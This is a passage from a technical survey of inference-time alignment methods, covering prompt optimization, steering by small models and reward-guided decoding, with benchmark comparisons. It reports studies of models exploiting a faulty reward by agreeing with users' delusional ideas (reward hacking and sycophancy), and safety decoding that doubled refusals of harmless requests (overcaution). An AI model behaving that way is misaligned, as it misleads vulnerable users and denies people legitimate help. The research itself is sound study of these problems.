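| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA scored about 6 points higher than GRPO on average. It scored higher on five tasks and lower on AIME, which requires long calculations and where general advice may help less. Its advantage was greatest on HotpotQA and HoVer. The revised prompt for HotpotQA explained how to search for information missing from the first document, a kind of strategy that instructions can convey.

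The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. GEPA's complete searches used 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO, not counting calls to the model that revises the prompts. GRPO training may also have ended too early. On HotpotQA, GRPO gained only one point in 24,000 rollouts, and Agrawal and colleagues note that recent projects have used up to hundreds of thousands.

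GEPA also works on models whose weights outsiders can't change. It raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini from 53.0 to 65.2. Prompts can also be reused across models, whereas weight updates for one model are of no direct use to a different one. GPT-4.1 mini improved by 9 points with unchanged prompts that GEPA had developed on Qwen3 8B.

### Learning from comparisons without gradients

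*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Cai, Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses GRPO's comparison of answers without updating the model's weights. Like GRPO, the method samples a group of answers to each question and scores them. When a group contains both good and bad answers, the model summarizes each attempt, explains why some did better and writes a short lesson. It then adds the lesson to a library, or uses it to revise or delete an earlier one. The library goes into the prompt for later questions.

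The researchers used 100 math problems, five answers per problem and three passes through the set. They applied the method to DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, an open 671-billion-parameter model that could also run code. Its score rose from 80.0% to 82.7% on AIME 2024 and from 67.9% to 73.3% on AIME 2025, at a cost of about $18. On a web-search test, lessons from 100 search tasks raised its score from 63.2% to 67.8%.

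Cai and colleagues compare these results with models of 32 billion parameters that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning for $10,000 or more. The best of those scored 67.0% on AIME 2024 and 59.8% on AIME 2025. But DeepSeek's model had beaten both scores before it received any lessons, so the comparison mainly shows the value of starting with a larger model. The gains on models of similar size are more informative:

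| Starting model | Method | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning (ReTool) | 29.6% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Training-Free GRPO | 29.1% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Training-Free GRPO | 13.5% | 14.9% |

Reinforcement learning improved a 32-billion-parameter model by 37 points, and the lessons improved another model by 4 points. The lessons were far cheaper but did not replace training. With the lessons, the reasoning model QwQ-32B fell from 27.5% to 25.5% on web search. Cai and colleagues suggest that a model must be capable enough to benefit, though the drop was one question out of 51.

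The model did learn something from attempting problems. When DeepSeek's model wrote the same amount of advice without attempting any, its AIME scores fell slightly. When it learned without the correct answers, its AIME 2025 score rose by only 1 point instead of 5.4, so most of the benefit depended on reliable scoring. A developer can also easily replace a set of math lessons with one for web search. ReTool, by contrast, scored 18.3% on web search after its math training, compared with 31.9% for the model it started from.

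### What later tests found

By 2026, researchers had tested GEPA on newer models and compared it with longer reinforcement learning. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran it on DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, but did not compare it with reinforcement learning. On 250 problems from MATH-500, GEPA raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% for the DeepSeek model and from 82.8% to 90.4% for the Qwen model. The DeepSeek model improved mainly because more of its answers were complete and in a form the grader could read, while the Qwen model solved more problems.

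On HotpotQA, GEPA helped neither model. For the Qwen model, it found nothing better than the one-line prompt it started with. The test was easier than the original one because the models received the relevant documents instead of having to search for them, so a better prompt had less to improve.

The study also explains why an apparent improvement can vanish. An optimizer that tries many prompts and keeps the best one will partly select for luck. If k prompts are all equally good, the best will appear to beat the starting prompt by roughly

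(σ / √n) · √(2 ln k)

where n is the number of validation tasks and σ is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between two prompts' scores. For DeepSeek's model on HotpotQA, with n = 100, k = 9 and σ = 0.181, this gives 3.8 points. GEPA's best prompt gained only 1.3 points in validation and did slightly worse than the original on new questions. Giummarra and colleagues treat the formula as a rough guide, because successive prompts resemble each other and are not independent attempts.

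In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) ran reinforcement learning until it stopped improving. It needed about 20 to 160 times as many model calls as GEPA but usually reached a higher score. In two of their three settings, no prompt fully matched it. This helps reconcile the conflicting results, because prompt revision improves faster, but weight updates can reach higher scores when many model calls are available.

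Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), who include GEPA's lead author, Agrawal, reached a similar conclusion in *Learning, Fast and Slow*. They write that changing the context typically can't match the gains from changing the weights. Their method alternates between revising a set of prompts with GEPA and training the model with those prompts in place. On a hard version of HoVer, the trained weights and revised prompts together scored 21.2%, compared with 11.6% for the trained weights with the original prompt and 10.6% for the revised prompts with the original weights. In mathematics, almost all of the gain came from the weights. For that test, the researchers used a Qwen base model that they had first fine-tuned on mathematical reasoning, and they consider the result consistent with the model's weaker ability to follow instructions.

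At the same reward, the combination also kept the model closer to its starting point, with a KL divergence up to 70% lower than with reinforcement learning alone. This is apparently because the prompts held information that training would otherwise have had to encode in the weights.

Most of these tests measure skill at a task, which is only one part of alignment. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a less encouraging result on flattery. GEPA searched for an instruction that would make Qwen3-8B endorse users' actions only where people had done so in response to the same prompts. In about 8,000 scored attempts, it never found one that improved on the original system prompt. The experiment covered one model and one way of scoring, but it suggests that some tendencies are hard to correct with instructions alone.

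### Prompts that people can read and edit

People can read a revised prompt, which is a clear advantage over revised weights. Biddulph and Carroll tested how much this helps when the reward is faulty. In one setting, simulated users asked whether a delusional idea was true, and the reward favored agreeing with users who trusted AI and giving sensible answers to skeptical ones. Both GEPA and reinforcement learning exploited such faults.

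The prompts that caused frequent exploitation usually contained instructions that openly described the strategy, whereas the models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. After another model deleted those instructions from the prompts, scores on the faulty reward fell, but exploitation became rarer and scores on a sounder measure rose.

This result has three limitations. The researchers told the editing model which exploit to look for. They studied only exploits simple enough to need no written reasoning, where a model has little reason to mention its strategy. A few prompts also caused exploitation indirectly, without describing it.

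### The limits of working through the input

A prompt has to fit into the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. Llama 2's window held 4,096 tokens, so an eight-example version of URIAL would have filled half of it. Newer models have much larger windows, but Zhao and colleagues' scores levelled off long before Llama-3.1-8B's window was full. Automatic revision also tends to produce long prompts. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA improved a prompt for checking an AI agent's actions by 1.5 and 2.8 points on two measures, but lengthened it from 358 to 1,599 tokens. Some of that length may be unnecessary, since Biddulph and Carroll could often shorten their prompts substantially without lowering the reward.

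Instructions can also conflict. The system prompt, retrieved rules, examples and user's message all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model learns which parts should take priority only through training. Developers can state an order of priority, but that statement is more text in the same sequence. Even harmless additions can make a model follow its instructions wrongly. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal to search for prompts that hurt performance, it found one that added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to an ordinary math prompt. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because it copied the placeholder "<final answer>" from the formatting instructions instead of giving its answer.

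System prompts barely change some behavior. In an early version of one of Biddulph and Carroll's tasks, the user's message asked the model to criticize its own work. The model rarely did so, regardless of the system prompt, until the researchers made the user's request more forceful.

Under plain sampling, even an effective instruction can't make a forbidden answer impossible, because the softmax gives every token a probability above zero. If a system prompt reduced investment advice from a bank's chatbot to one answer in 10,000, a million answers would still include about 100 violations. Ruling out a token completely requires control over decoding.

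## During decoding: correcting token probabilities with a second model

A developer who controls decoding can change the probability of any token, but has to know which tokens to change and by how much. Comparing a small fine-tuned model with its untuned version shows how fine-tuning changed each token's probability, and a program can apply the same changes to a much larger model without updating its weights. The approach assumes that a small model can learn how to respond, while the large one contributes the knowledge it gained in pretraining.

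### Adding one model's changes to another

At every step, three models process the same text, and a program combines their predictions for the next token:

log p = log p_large + α · (log p_small-tuned − log p_small-untuned)

It then rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number α sets the strength of the correction. Raw logits work as well as log-probabilities, because the two differ by the same amount for every token and the rescaling removes that amount. Here is an example with three tokens:

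| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Small model, tuned | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Small model, untuned | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Combined, α = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Combined, α = 1 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Combined, α = 2 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.08 |

At α = 1, the program multiplies each of the large model's probabilities by the ratio of the small tuned model's probability for that token to the small untuned model's. The products are 0.7 × 1/3 ≈ 0.23, 0.2 × 7/3 ≈ 0.47 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and dividing them by their sum, 0.8, gives the final probabilities. Token B becomes more likely than A, but by less than in the small tuned model, because A's initial lead over B was larger in the large model.

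Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, derived the rule from DPO's implicit reward. They take this reward from the small pair and use it to tilt the large model's distribution:

π(y|x) = π_large(y|x) · [π_small-tuned(y|x) / π_small-untuned(y|x)] / Z(x)

Raising the ratio to the power α has the same effect as dividing β by α, so α = 2 halves the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

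This formula applies to whole answers, for which nobody can compute Z(x). Mitchell and colleagues therefore rescale the probabilities at each token, which gives the rule above. This is exact if the large model is the same as the small untuned model and α is 1, because the two cancel and leave the tuned model. Otherwise it is an approximation, because it ignores how each token affects what could follow.

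### How much of fine-tuning carries over

The rule is older than DPO. DExperts (2021) used it to control properties such as toxicity by adding the logits of an "expert" model and subtracting those of an "anti-expert". In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) applied it to instruction tuning in general and called this proxy-tuning. They steered larger Llama-2 base models with the 7B chat model and its untuned version.

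| Model | Win rate on open-ended instructions | Math word problems | Toxic continuations | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | TruthfulQA, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, tuned | 82.5% | 23.0% | 0.0% | 55.9% | 81.3% |
| 70B, untuned | 3.7% | 9.6% | 67.4% | 42.3% | 53.9% |
| 70B, proxy-tuned | 88.0% | 32.0% | 0.0% | 59.2% | 85.1% |
| 70B, tuned | 90.4% | 51.8% | 0.0% | 68.3% | 79.6% |

On average, proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the untuned and tuned 70B models, and 91% of the gap at 13B. These averages overstate what the method adds, because the 7B chat model alone closes about 76% of the gap at 70B by the same measure. It does so well because it already follows instructions and avoids toxic text. In math, proxy-tuning closed only about half of the gap.

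On TruthfulQA's open-ended questions, which invite common misconceptions, the proxy-tuned model beat the tuned one, mainly because more of its answers were true (92.3% against 85.8%). Liu and colleagues suggest that leaving the weights unchanged may preserve knowledge that fine-tuning damages. The correction also seemed to affect reasoning and style more than facts. In the 13B model's math answers, it raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left side of equations, where the model sets up the calculation, and by 0.056 on the right side, where only one result is correct.

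Steering a large general model with a small code model helped much less. CodeLlama-7B-Python alone solved 68.9% of the problems in a Python test within ten attempts. Using it to steer the 70B base model raised this to 70.7%, but using it to steer the 13B model lowered it to 65.7%. A 70B model trained directly on code solved 89.2%.

Mitchell and colleagues, who call the method emulated fine-tuning, used it to find out what each stage of training contributes. A large base model corrected by a small pair closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and large tuned models, averaged over three model families. Correcting a small base model with a large pair mostly improved helpfulness.

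The 70% and Liu and colleagues' 88% are measured from different starting points. With the small tuned model's score as the starting point, proxy-tuning achieved only 31% of the possible gain in math in the table above. Mitchell and colleagues' factuality scores are noisy because GPT-4 counted the errors, and it agreed with human raters only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained any. In the disagreements the researchers checked, however, GPT-4 was usually right.

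### Alignment strength as a dial

Someone who has a tuned model and its reference can use α to adjust how strongly aligned the output is. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) proves that the ideal aligned models for different values of β are all mixtures of the same two distributions:

p ∝ π_ref^(1−α) · π_tuned^α

This is the earlier rule with the reference model in place of both untuned models. An α of 0 gives the reference model, an α of 1 gives the tuned model, and higher values imitate stronger alignment than the developer trained for. In the toy case with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, α = 2 turns the distribution for β = 1 into the one for β = 0.5. With real models the method works token by token, so it only approximates the mixture. A provider could choose a different α for each user or task. A developer could try many values of α and then retrain the model only at the most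 promising strength.

Even on a single test, a stronger correction can improve one quality of the answers and worsen another. When Liu and colleagues varied α between 0.2 and 2 on TruthfulQA, answers kept getting more truthful as α rose, but they were most informative at 0.4. A likely reason is that a stronger correction makes the model decline to answer more often.

The rule can also combine several goals by adding a separate difference for each. Mitchell and colleagues used DPO to train one 7B model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then mixed their implicit rewards in varying proportions. This produced a smooth trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness without further training. Applying the same mixtures to a 70B base model gave better combinations of the two.

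### Two prompts instead of two models

A single model can provide both sides of the comparison if a program runs it with two different prompts. The method in *SDA* runs a model with and without an alignment instruction and exaggerates the difference:

log p = log p_with + k · a · (log p_with − log p_without)

The constant k sets the overall strength of the correction. The factor a depends on how an outside model scores a first draft of the answer. This factor is 0 for a draft that scores 100 out of 100 and about 0.46 for one that scores 50, so worse drafts lead to stronger corrections. The method also lowers the temperature where the two distributions differ most.

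The researchers compared eight open models with and without the method. Over the full test sets, the method's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 61 percentage points for helpfulness, 28 for honesty and 11 for harmlessness. But GPT-4.1 both scored the drafts and judged the final answers, so part of the gain may reflect that model's preferences.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions*, fitted two prompts to data, one that makes the model refuse harmful requests and one that makes it comply with everything. During decoding, the method subtracts a multiple of the logits produced with the second prompt from those produced with the first. Fitting the prompts takes 600 sample answers and a few minutes on a graphics processor. But the prompts consist of vectors instead of words, so the method needs access to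 the model's internals.

Across seven models and five sets of harmful requests, the share of harmless answers rose from 71% with an ordinary safety prompt to 92%. Much of this improvement did not require fitting, since contrasting the safety prompt with no system prompt raised the share to 85%.

Contrasting prompts can also adapt a model to one person's wishes, such as a dislike of games in advice on studying. Linear Alignment changes the probability of each token to suit a stated preference, while *REAR* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) uses the contrast to rank partial or finished answers. *REAR* scores an answer by adding λ times its log-probability with the preference in the prompt to (1 − λ) times its log-probability without it. This is the formula from *SDA* with λ − 1 in place of k · a, so values of λ above 1 exaggerate the effect of the preference.

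### A tuned model against its own reference

Even a perfectly trained DPO model can favor a worse answer, because its probabilities still partly reflect those of the reference model. In the toy case at β = 1, answer B has a probability of 0.38 and answer C only 0.34, although C has the higher reward. Dividing by the reference model's probabilities removes this bias and puts C first. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, use that ratio to choose each token:

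1. A program computes the next-token probabilities under the DPO model and under the supervised model from which DPO training started.
2. It discards every token that the DPO model gives less than a tenth of the probability of its top token.
3. Among the remaining tokens, it picks the one whose probability DPO training raised by the largest factor.

The third step amounts to raising α without limit, so the second step is essential. Without it, a token whose probability had risen from one in a billion to one in a million would outscore almost any sensible choice. Ordinary grammatical words would rarely score highest, because both models already give them high probabilities.

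On the open model OLMo-2-7B-DPO, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the method's answers to those from greedy decoding 71.5% of the time. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, people preferred them 58.7% of the time. The size of that lead is uncertain because the study's 502 judgments were spread over several comparisons.

The advantage was smaller when DPO had updated all of the model's weights rather than only a LoRA adapter. In 3 of 12 such tests, a version of emulated fine-tuning that amounts to decoding-time realignment got a higher reward. Results on models trained with PPO were mixed. Berdoz and colleagues explain that PPO does not preserve the gap between the two models' probabilities that their method uses. Running both models on a single processor roughly halves decoding speed.

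### Help only where the large model is uncertain

Most tokens need little correction. Mitchell and colleagues found that the small tuned model and the full combination usually made similar predictions and differed sharply on only a few tokens. They therefore had the small tuned model draft several tokens and the other models check them all at once, keeping the draft up to the first disagreement. This made decoding about 2.5 times faster with identical output.

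Nudging, a 2025 method, uses a small aligned model only where the large base model is uncertain. If the probability of the large model's top token is above a threshold, such as 40%, the program keeps that token. Otherwise it uses the small model's top token, and the large model continues from there.

Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *To Intervene or Not*, tested Nudging on many pairs drawn from nine models and found that the results depended heavily on the pair and the task. Gemma-3-1B raised the accuracy of the base model Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school math from 11% to 59%, whereas Qwen3-1.7B raised it only to 27%. A fine-tuned version of the base model scored 87%. On TruthfulQA, the same two small models lowered the base model's score from 58% to 45% and 48%, respectively. Small Qwen models did not improve larger Qwen models on any of the six benchmarks, so pairing models from the same family does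 not guarantee an improvement.

Pairs in which the small model supplied more than about 20% of the tokens tended to do worse. Gan and colleagues think the small model often struggles at the same difficult points as the large one. A bad token then makes the rest of the answer less certain, which triggers further interventions. Limiting the small model to 15% of tokens lowered math accuracy in all four pairs they tested, because it removed good suggestions along with bad ones. The overlap between the two models' likely tokens did not predict success. A short trial can reveal a high rate of intervention, but developers still have to test each pair.

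Gan and colleagues also tried averaging the two models' probabilities at uncertain tokens, giving more weight to the more confident model. In full-size tests, this improved accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, which was within the margin of error. Their comparison of many model pairs used only 100 questions per benchmark, and such small samples can be unreliable. With Qwen's help, Llama-3.1-8B scored 3% on a sample of the safety test XSTest but 52% on the full set.

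### Restoring refusals across model families

Fine-tuning a model for a field such as medicine or finance can weaken its refusals. A small, well-aligned model could help restore them, but earlier methods that mix two models' probabilities, such as SafeDecoding, require a shared vocabulary. Models from different families usually divide text into different tokens. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) developed ALIGNBEAM to work across vocabularies:

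1. At each of the first few steps, a program takes the 50 most probable tokens of a safe model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and converts them to text.
2. It looks up that text in the specialist's vocabulary. When the models come from different families, about 12% of the tokens have no single equivalent, and the program drops them.
3. For the tokens that remain, it averages the two models' probabilities and rescales them.
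4. It builds three different openings in this way, usually six tokens long. The specialist finishes each one alone, and a small judge model picks the least harmful answer.

A short opening is often enough because a model that has begun to refuse usually continues. The math model, however, began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer, so Chawla and colleagues extended the mixed opening to 20 tokens. The table shows how often the models refused harmful requests.

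| Model | AdvBench, before | AdvBench, after | HarmBench, before | HarmBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical (MedLlama-3-8B) | 40.2% | 91.7% | 16.8% | 78.4% |
| Finance (Finance-Llama3-8B) | 29.6% | 94.8% | 23.4% | 79.6% |
| Math (DeepSeek-Math-7B) | 11.2% | 80.6% | 12.6% | 63.5% |
| Average, including two general base models | 38.1% | 91.5% | 25.9% | 76.4% |

Refusals barely rose on WildJailbreak, from 19.5% to 21.0%, because its longer prompts can draw out harmful content after the mixed opening has ended. The safe model's excessive caution also carried over. On OR-Bench-Hard, which tests harmless requests that look alarming, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate about doubled, from 11.0% to 22.3%.

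Accuracy fell by only 0.4 points on each of two tests, one in math and one in medicine. But Chawla and colleagues measured accuracy with a single opening and a more permissive prompt for the safe model, whereas they measured refusals with three openings and a judge. The medical model also answered only 13.1% of the questions correctly to begin with, so its score had little room to fall. Answers took 4.6 to 6.6 times as long as normal with three openings. A single opening took about twice as long as normal and kept about 80% of the safety gain.

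Forcing Llama-3.1-8B to start its answer with a fixed refusal is much simpler and did almost as well. The model refused 97.7% of AdvBench prompts, compared with 94.4% for ALIGNBEAM, and its refusal rate on the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard was only slightly higher, at 23.7%.

### What these methods require

The basic rule needs the large model's probabilities for every token in its vocabulary, which commercial interfaces do not provide. Liu and colleagues tried proxy-tuning on GPT-3.5 when its interface returned only the top five tokens and could not continue a partial answer, so they had to use multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers. Accuracy on recent news rose only from 54.2% to 56.5%, even though they had trained the small model on articles retrieved for those questions. The methods therefore suit developers who use open models or run their own, and these developers could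 usually fine-tune the large model instead if they could afford it.

Running extra models also adds computation at every token. Two 7B models add roughly a fifth to the computation of a 70B model, while a second 70B model doubles it. Differences in vocabulary are a smaller obstacle than they used to be. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) describes a way to combine models with different vocabularies over bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of tokens. Steering Llama-3.1-8B this way with a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models gave better results than either the Llama base model or the small tuned model alone.

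Someone also has to train the aligned model that supplies the correction, unless both sides of the contrast come from prompts. The Llama-2 chat model used for proxy-tuning, for example, had gone through supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. A poorly calibrated aligned model passes its faults on to the combined system. When Chawla and colleagues applied ALIGNBEAM to Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the combined system refused 41% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard with a 7B safe model and 63% with a 0.5B one.

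## During decoding: guiding the text with a reward model or search

A developer who has preference data but no tuned model to supply corrections can train a reward model and use it to guide the language model during decoding. The aim is to approximate the tilted distribution one step at a time. Since the reward applies only to finished answers, the methods in this section differ mainly in how they estimate the final reward from a partial answer.

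### Scoring each candidate token

The simplest method gives the reward model the unfinished text. In *ARGS* (2024), Khanov, Burapacheep and Li do this at every token:

1. The language model computes its next-token probabilities, and a program keeps the k most likely tokens.
2. The program adds each candidate to the text so far, and the reward model scores the k results.
3. Each candidate's total score is its log-probability plus w times its reward.
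4. The program picks the candidate with the highest total, adds it to the text and starts again.

Suppose a customer asks the bank's chatbot about a share, and the answer so far is "You should". With k = 3 and w = 1.5, one step might look like this:

| Candidate | Probability | Reward | Total score | Probability after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| buy | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.69 − 1.50 = −2.19 | 0.17 |
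| ask | 0.3 | 0.2 | −1.20 + 0.30 = −0.90 | 0.61 |
| consider | 0.2 | −0.2 | −1.61 − 0.30 = −1.91 | 0.22 |

The program picks "ask". If w were below about 0.43, it would still pick "buy". The last column applies to a variant that samples a token instead of taking the best one. It follows the formula for the tilted distribution, with w in place of 1/β and single tokens in place of whole answers.

Khanov and colleagues tested the method on a LLaMA-7B model they had fine-tuned on preferred answers. With k = 10 and w = 1.5, the average reward rose by 19.6% over greedy decoding. The same reward model guided the text and measured the gain, so some gain was almost guaranteed. GPT-4, a separate judge, rated the method's answers at least as good as those from greedy decoding for 64% of 300 prompts. Raising w too far lowered even the reward, perhaps because the method then favored tokens that scored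 well immediately but led to worse answers.

The researchers also trained a smaller model, OPT-1.3B, with PPO and DPO. The average reward was 5.98 for ARGS, 5.88 for PPO and 5.65 for DPO, but these scores again came from the reward model that had guided ARGS. In a separate comparison, GPT-4 rated ARGS's responses as better than or tied with PPO's 72% of the time. On a 2.7-billion-parameter model, generating text with ARGS took about 1.9 times as long as with greedy decoding.

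### Why a reward model can misjudge fragments

Reward models learn from comparisons of complete answers, so their training doesn't determine how they score partial ones. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model can fit its training data perfectly and still give a partial answer any score. In the paper's extreme example, every partial answer scores 0 and only the complete answer gets its true reward. ARGS would then choose every token except the last as if there were no reward model.

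Real reward models are less arbitrary than that, since neural networks tend to give similar scores to similar texts, but their scores for fragments can still mislead. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied ARGS to the base model Qwen3-1.7B. On ordinary instructions, the average score fell from 1.8 to −9.6, although answers to harmful requests improved slightly.

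Rashid and colleagues' remedy, PARGS, trains the reward model on partial answers, treating every opening of a preferred answer as better than the equally long opening of the rejected one. This is often wrong for a particular pair, because a bad answer can start well. With enough data, however, the difference between two openings' scores reflects the probability that the first belongs to the preferred answer. The generated text still follows the tilted distribution only approximately.

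The researchers compared the methods on three tasks and scored the answers with a different reward model. The table gives the average reward over 100 answers.

| Method | Summaries (GPT-2 Large) | Dialogue (Llama-2-7B) | Mixed instructions (Zephyr-7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |
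| Best of 10 finished answers | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

On summaries, PPO scored 2.41, about the same as PARGS. In GPT-4 evaluations, PARGS beat DPO on 59% of summaries and 65% of mixed instructions, but only 27% of dialogues. The DPO baseline on mixed instructions scored below ordinary sampling, which suggests it was trained badly, so the 65% result is weak evidence that PARGS is better than DPO.

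The reward model has to score ten candidates for every token, so the percentage of extra computation depends on its size relative to the language model. A reward model about 20 times smaller than Llama-2-7B added 47% to the computation per token. The same reward model added 430% with GPT-2 Large, a much smaller language model. Sampling ten complete answers adds 900% with either language model.

### Predicting the final reward

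Another reply to the objection is to train a model for the question that matters during decoding, which is how good the finished answer will probably be. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, call such a model a prefix scorer. It estimates a value function:

V(x, partial answer) = the average final reward if the reference model finishes the answer

If three quarters of the likely endings have a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, the value is 0.75. The program multiplies the probability of each possible next token by exp(λV), where V is the value after adding that token and λ sets the strength of the guidance.

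Mudgal and colleagues trained the scorer in two ways. In the first, adapted from an earlier method called FUDGE, the reference model writes complete answers, and the scorer learns to predict the final reward from every prefix. The reward of one answer is a noisy estimate of the average reward after a prefix, but the noise averages out over many answers. The second, CD-Q, works backward from the end. The scorer learns to value a finished answer at its reward and an unfinished one at the average of the values one token later, weighted by the reference model's probabilities.

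Even with a perfect value function, controlled decoding gives a slightly different result from the tilted distribution, because it uses the average reward instead of the soft value, which gives extra weight to high rewards. Suppose one token leads to a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, and another always leads to 1.2. The average rewards are 1 and 1.2, so controlled decoding favors the second token. At β = 1, the soft values are about 1.43 and 1.2, so the tilted distribution favors the first.

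In practice, errors in the scorer probably matter more than this difference. On pairs of answers from a test of helpfulness and harmlessness, a full reward model picked the preferred answer 71% of the time, and the prefix scorers only 63%. Guiding a small PaLM 2 model token by token improved these qualities only slightly.

A blockwise version did much better. The model writes K continuations of, for example, 32 tokens each, the scorer picks the best, and the process repeats from there. This method outperformed versions of the same model that the researchers had trained with PPO and IPO, a relative of DPO. The judge was the largest PaLM 2 model, which was separate from the reward model but belonged to the same family. The blockwise method still did worse than choosing among complete answers, and smaller blocks generally did worse than larger ones.

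Blocks have practical advantages, however. A program can show each block as soon as it chooses it, instead of waiting for several complete answers. When the only goal was longer replies, choosing among 6 continuations per block worked about as well as choosing among 50 complete answers. The same scorer also worked on a larger PaLM 2 model without retraining. Combined with a DPO model, the scorer gave similar results with 8 continuations per block to those it gave alone with 32, so the method can also complement fine-tuning.

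### Rewards for individual tokens

Scoring ten candidates separately is slow. *GenARM* (2024) avoids this by using a reward model that is itself a language model and gives every possible next token a score in a single pass. *PARM* (2025), which builds on it, gives the definition:

r(x,y) = Σ log π_r(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

Training still uses preferences between complete answers, but the reward of an answer is now defined as the sum of the log-probabilities that the reward model π_r gives its tokens. During decoding, the program adds a multiple of π_r's log-probability for each token to the main model's log-probability. This resembles proxy-tuning, except that one small model replaces the tuned and untuned pair.

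A developer who wants to balance several goals can train a separate reward model for each and combine their scores. PARM instead trains a single model whose parameters can shift toward one goal or another (*UniARM*, 2026).

Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMdoctor*, object that a preference for a whole answer does not reveal which tokens earned it. A model that has to spread the reward over all of them may credit neutral words such as "and". Their method looks for the important tokens first:

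1. The large model, or "patient", computes the probability of each token in a set of preferred and rejected answers. It does this once under an instruction to be helpful and once under an instruction to leave out critical information.
2. Tokens whose log-probabilities differ most between the two instructions count as important. The program ignores the rest.
3. Important tokens get a positive reward in preferred answers and a negative one in rejected answers.
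4. A smaller "doctor" model learns from these rewards. Its training relates the probability of every stretch of text to the scores at the start and end of that stretch.

The doctor model then guides the patient model in much the same way as GenARM's reward model guides its base model, with one pass of each model per token. Shen and colleagues compared several methods with a DPO baseline on 300 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. All the methods guided the same supervised fine-tuned LLaMA-7B model, and the baseline was that model after DPO training. GPT-4o, which was not used to compute the rewards, judged the answers. The table counts each tie as half a win.

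| Method | Score against DPO |
|---|---|
| ARGS | 26.2% |
| CARDS | 41.6% |
| GenARM | 52.3% |
| LLMdoctor | 61.0% |

ARGS clearly lost to DPO here, although it had slightly outscored DPO in its creators' own test, which used the reward model that guided ARGS as the judge. The models and data also differed, so the judge may not explain the whole reversal, but an outside judge is the fairer test. Replacing LLMdoctor's training objective with simpler ones lowered its score to about 53%, roughly level with GenARM.

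A 7B doctor also guided a 70B model from the Tulu 2 family. The guided model's answers beat those of the supervised 7B model 82.5% of the time on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of instruction following that corrects for length, compared with 82.0% for a 70B model trained with DPO. The difference is too small to show that the doctor is better, but matching DPO without updating the 70B model would be useful.

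### Searching among partial answers

ARGS never revises a token it has chosen, so one bad token can spoil the rest of an answer. Search methods keep several candidate continuations or allow backtracking. In *DeAL*, Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) describe decoding in general as a search in which a heuristic estimates how promising each possible continuation is. The heuristic can be a reward model or a simple rule, such as a length limit or a list of required keywords. Huang and colleagues report that search improves adherence to goals set in either way and combines well with RLHF and prompting.

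CARDS, the 2024 method in the table above, generates text one segment at a time. The language model extends a segment until its uncertainty about the next token is high, which often happens where a new phrase begins. A reward model then scores the text so far, and the program either accepts the new segment or discards it and draws another. Because the scored text ends at a natural break, it is closer to the complete answers the reward model was trained on.

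RAIN needs no reward model, because the language model evaluates its own partial text. If the text scores poorly, the program rewinds to an earlier point and generates another continuation. This requires no training at all, but it works only if the model can detect harm in its own text.

TreeBoN grows a tree of partial answers. It samples several openings, drops the weakest, extends each survivor in several ways and repeats this until the answers are complete. It compares unfinished answers using the implicit reward of a DPO model, which must be trained beforehand.

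Every additional branch requires more computation. One version of chunk-based search, a similar method that Hu and colleagues used for comparison, keeps two partial answers, extends each with four 16-token continuations, and then keeps the best two of the eight results. It therefore generates about eight tokens for each token of the final answer, and must also score the results. Pruning also depends on reliable scores for partial answers, since the search may discard early an answer that starts slowly but would end well.

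### Intervening only where the model is uncertain

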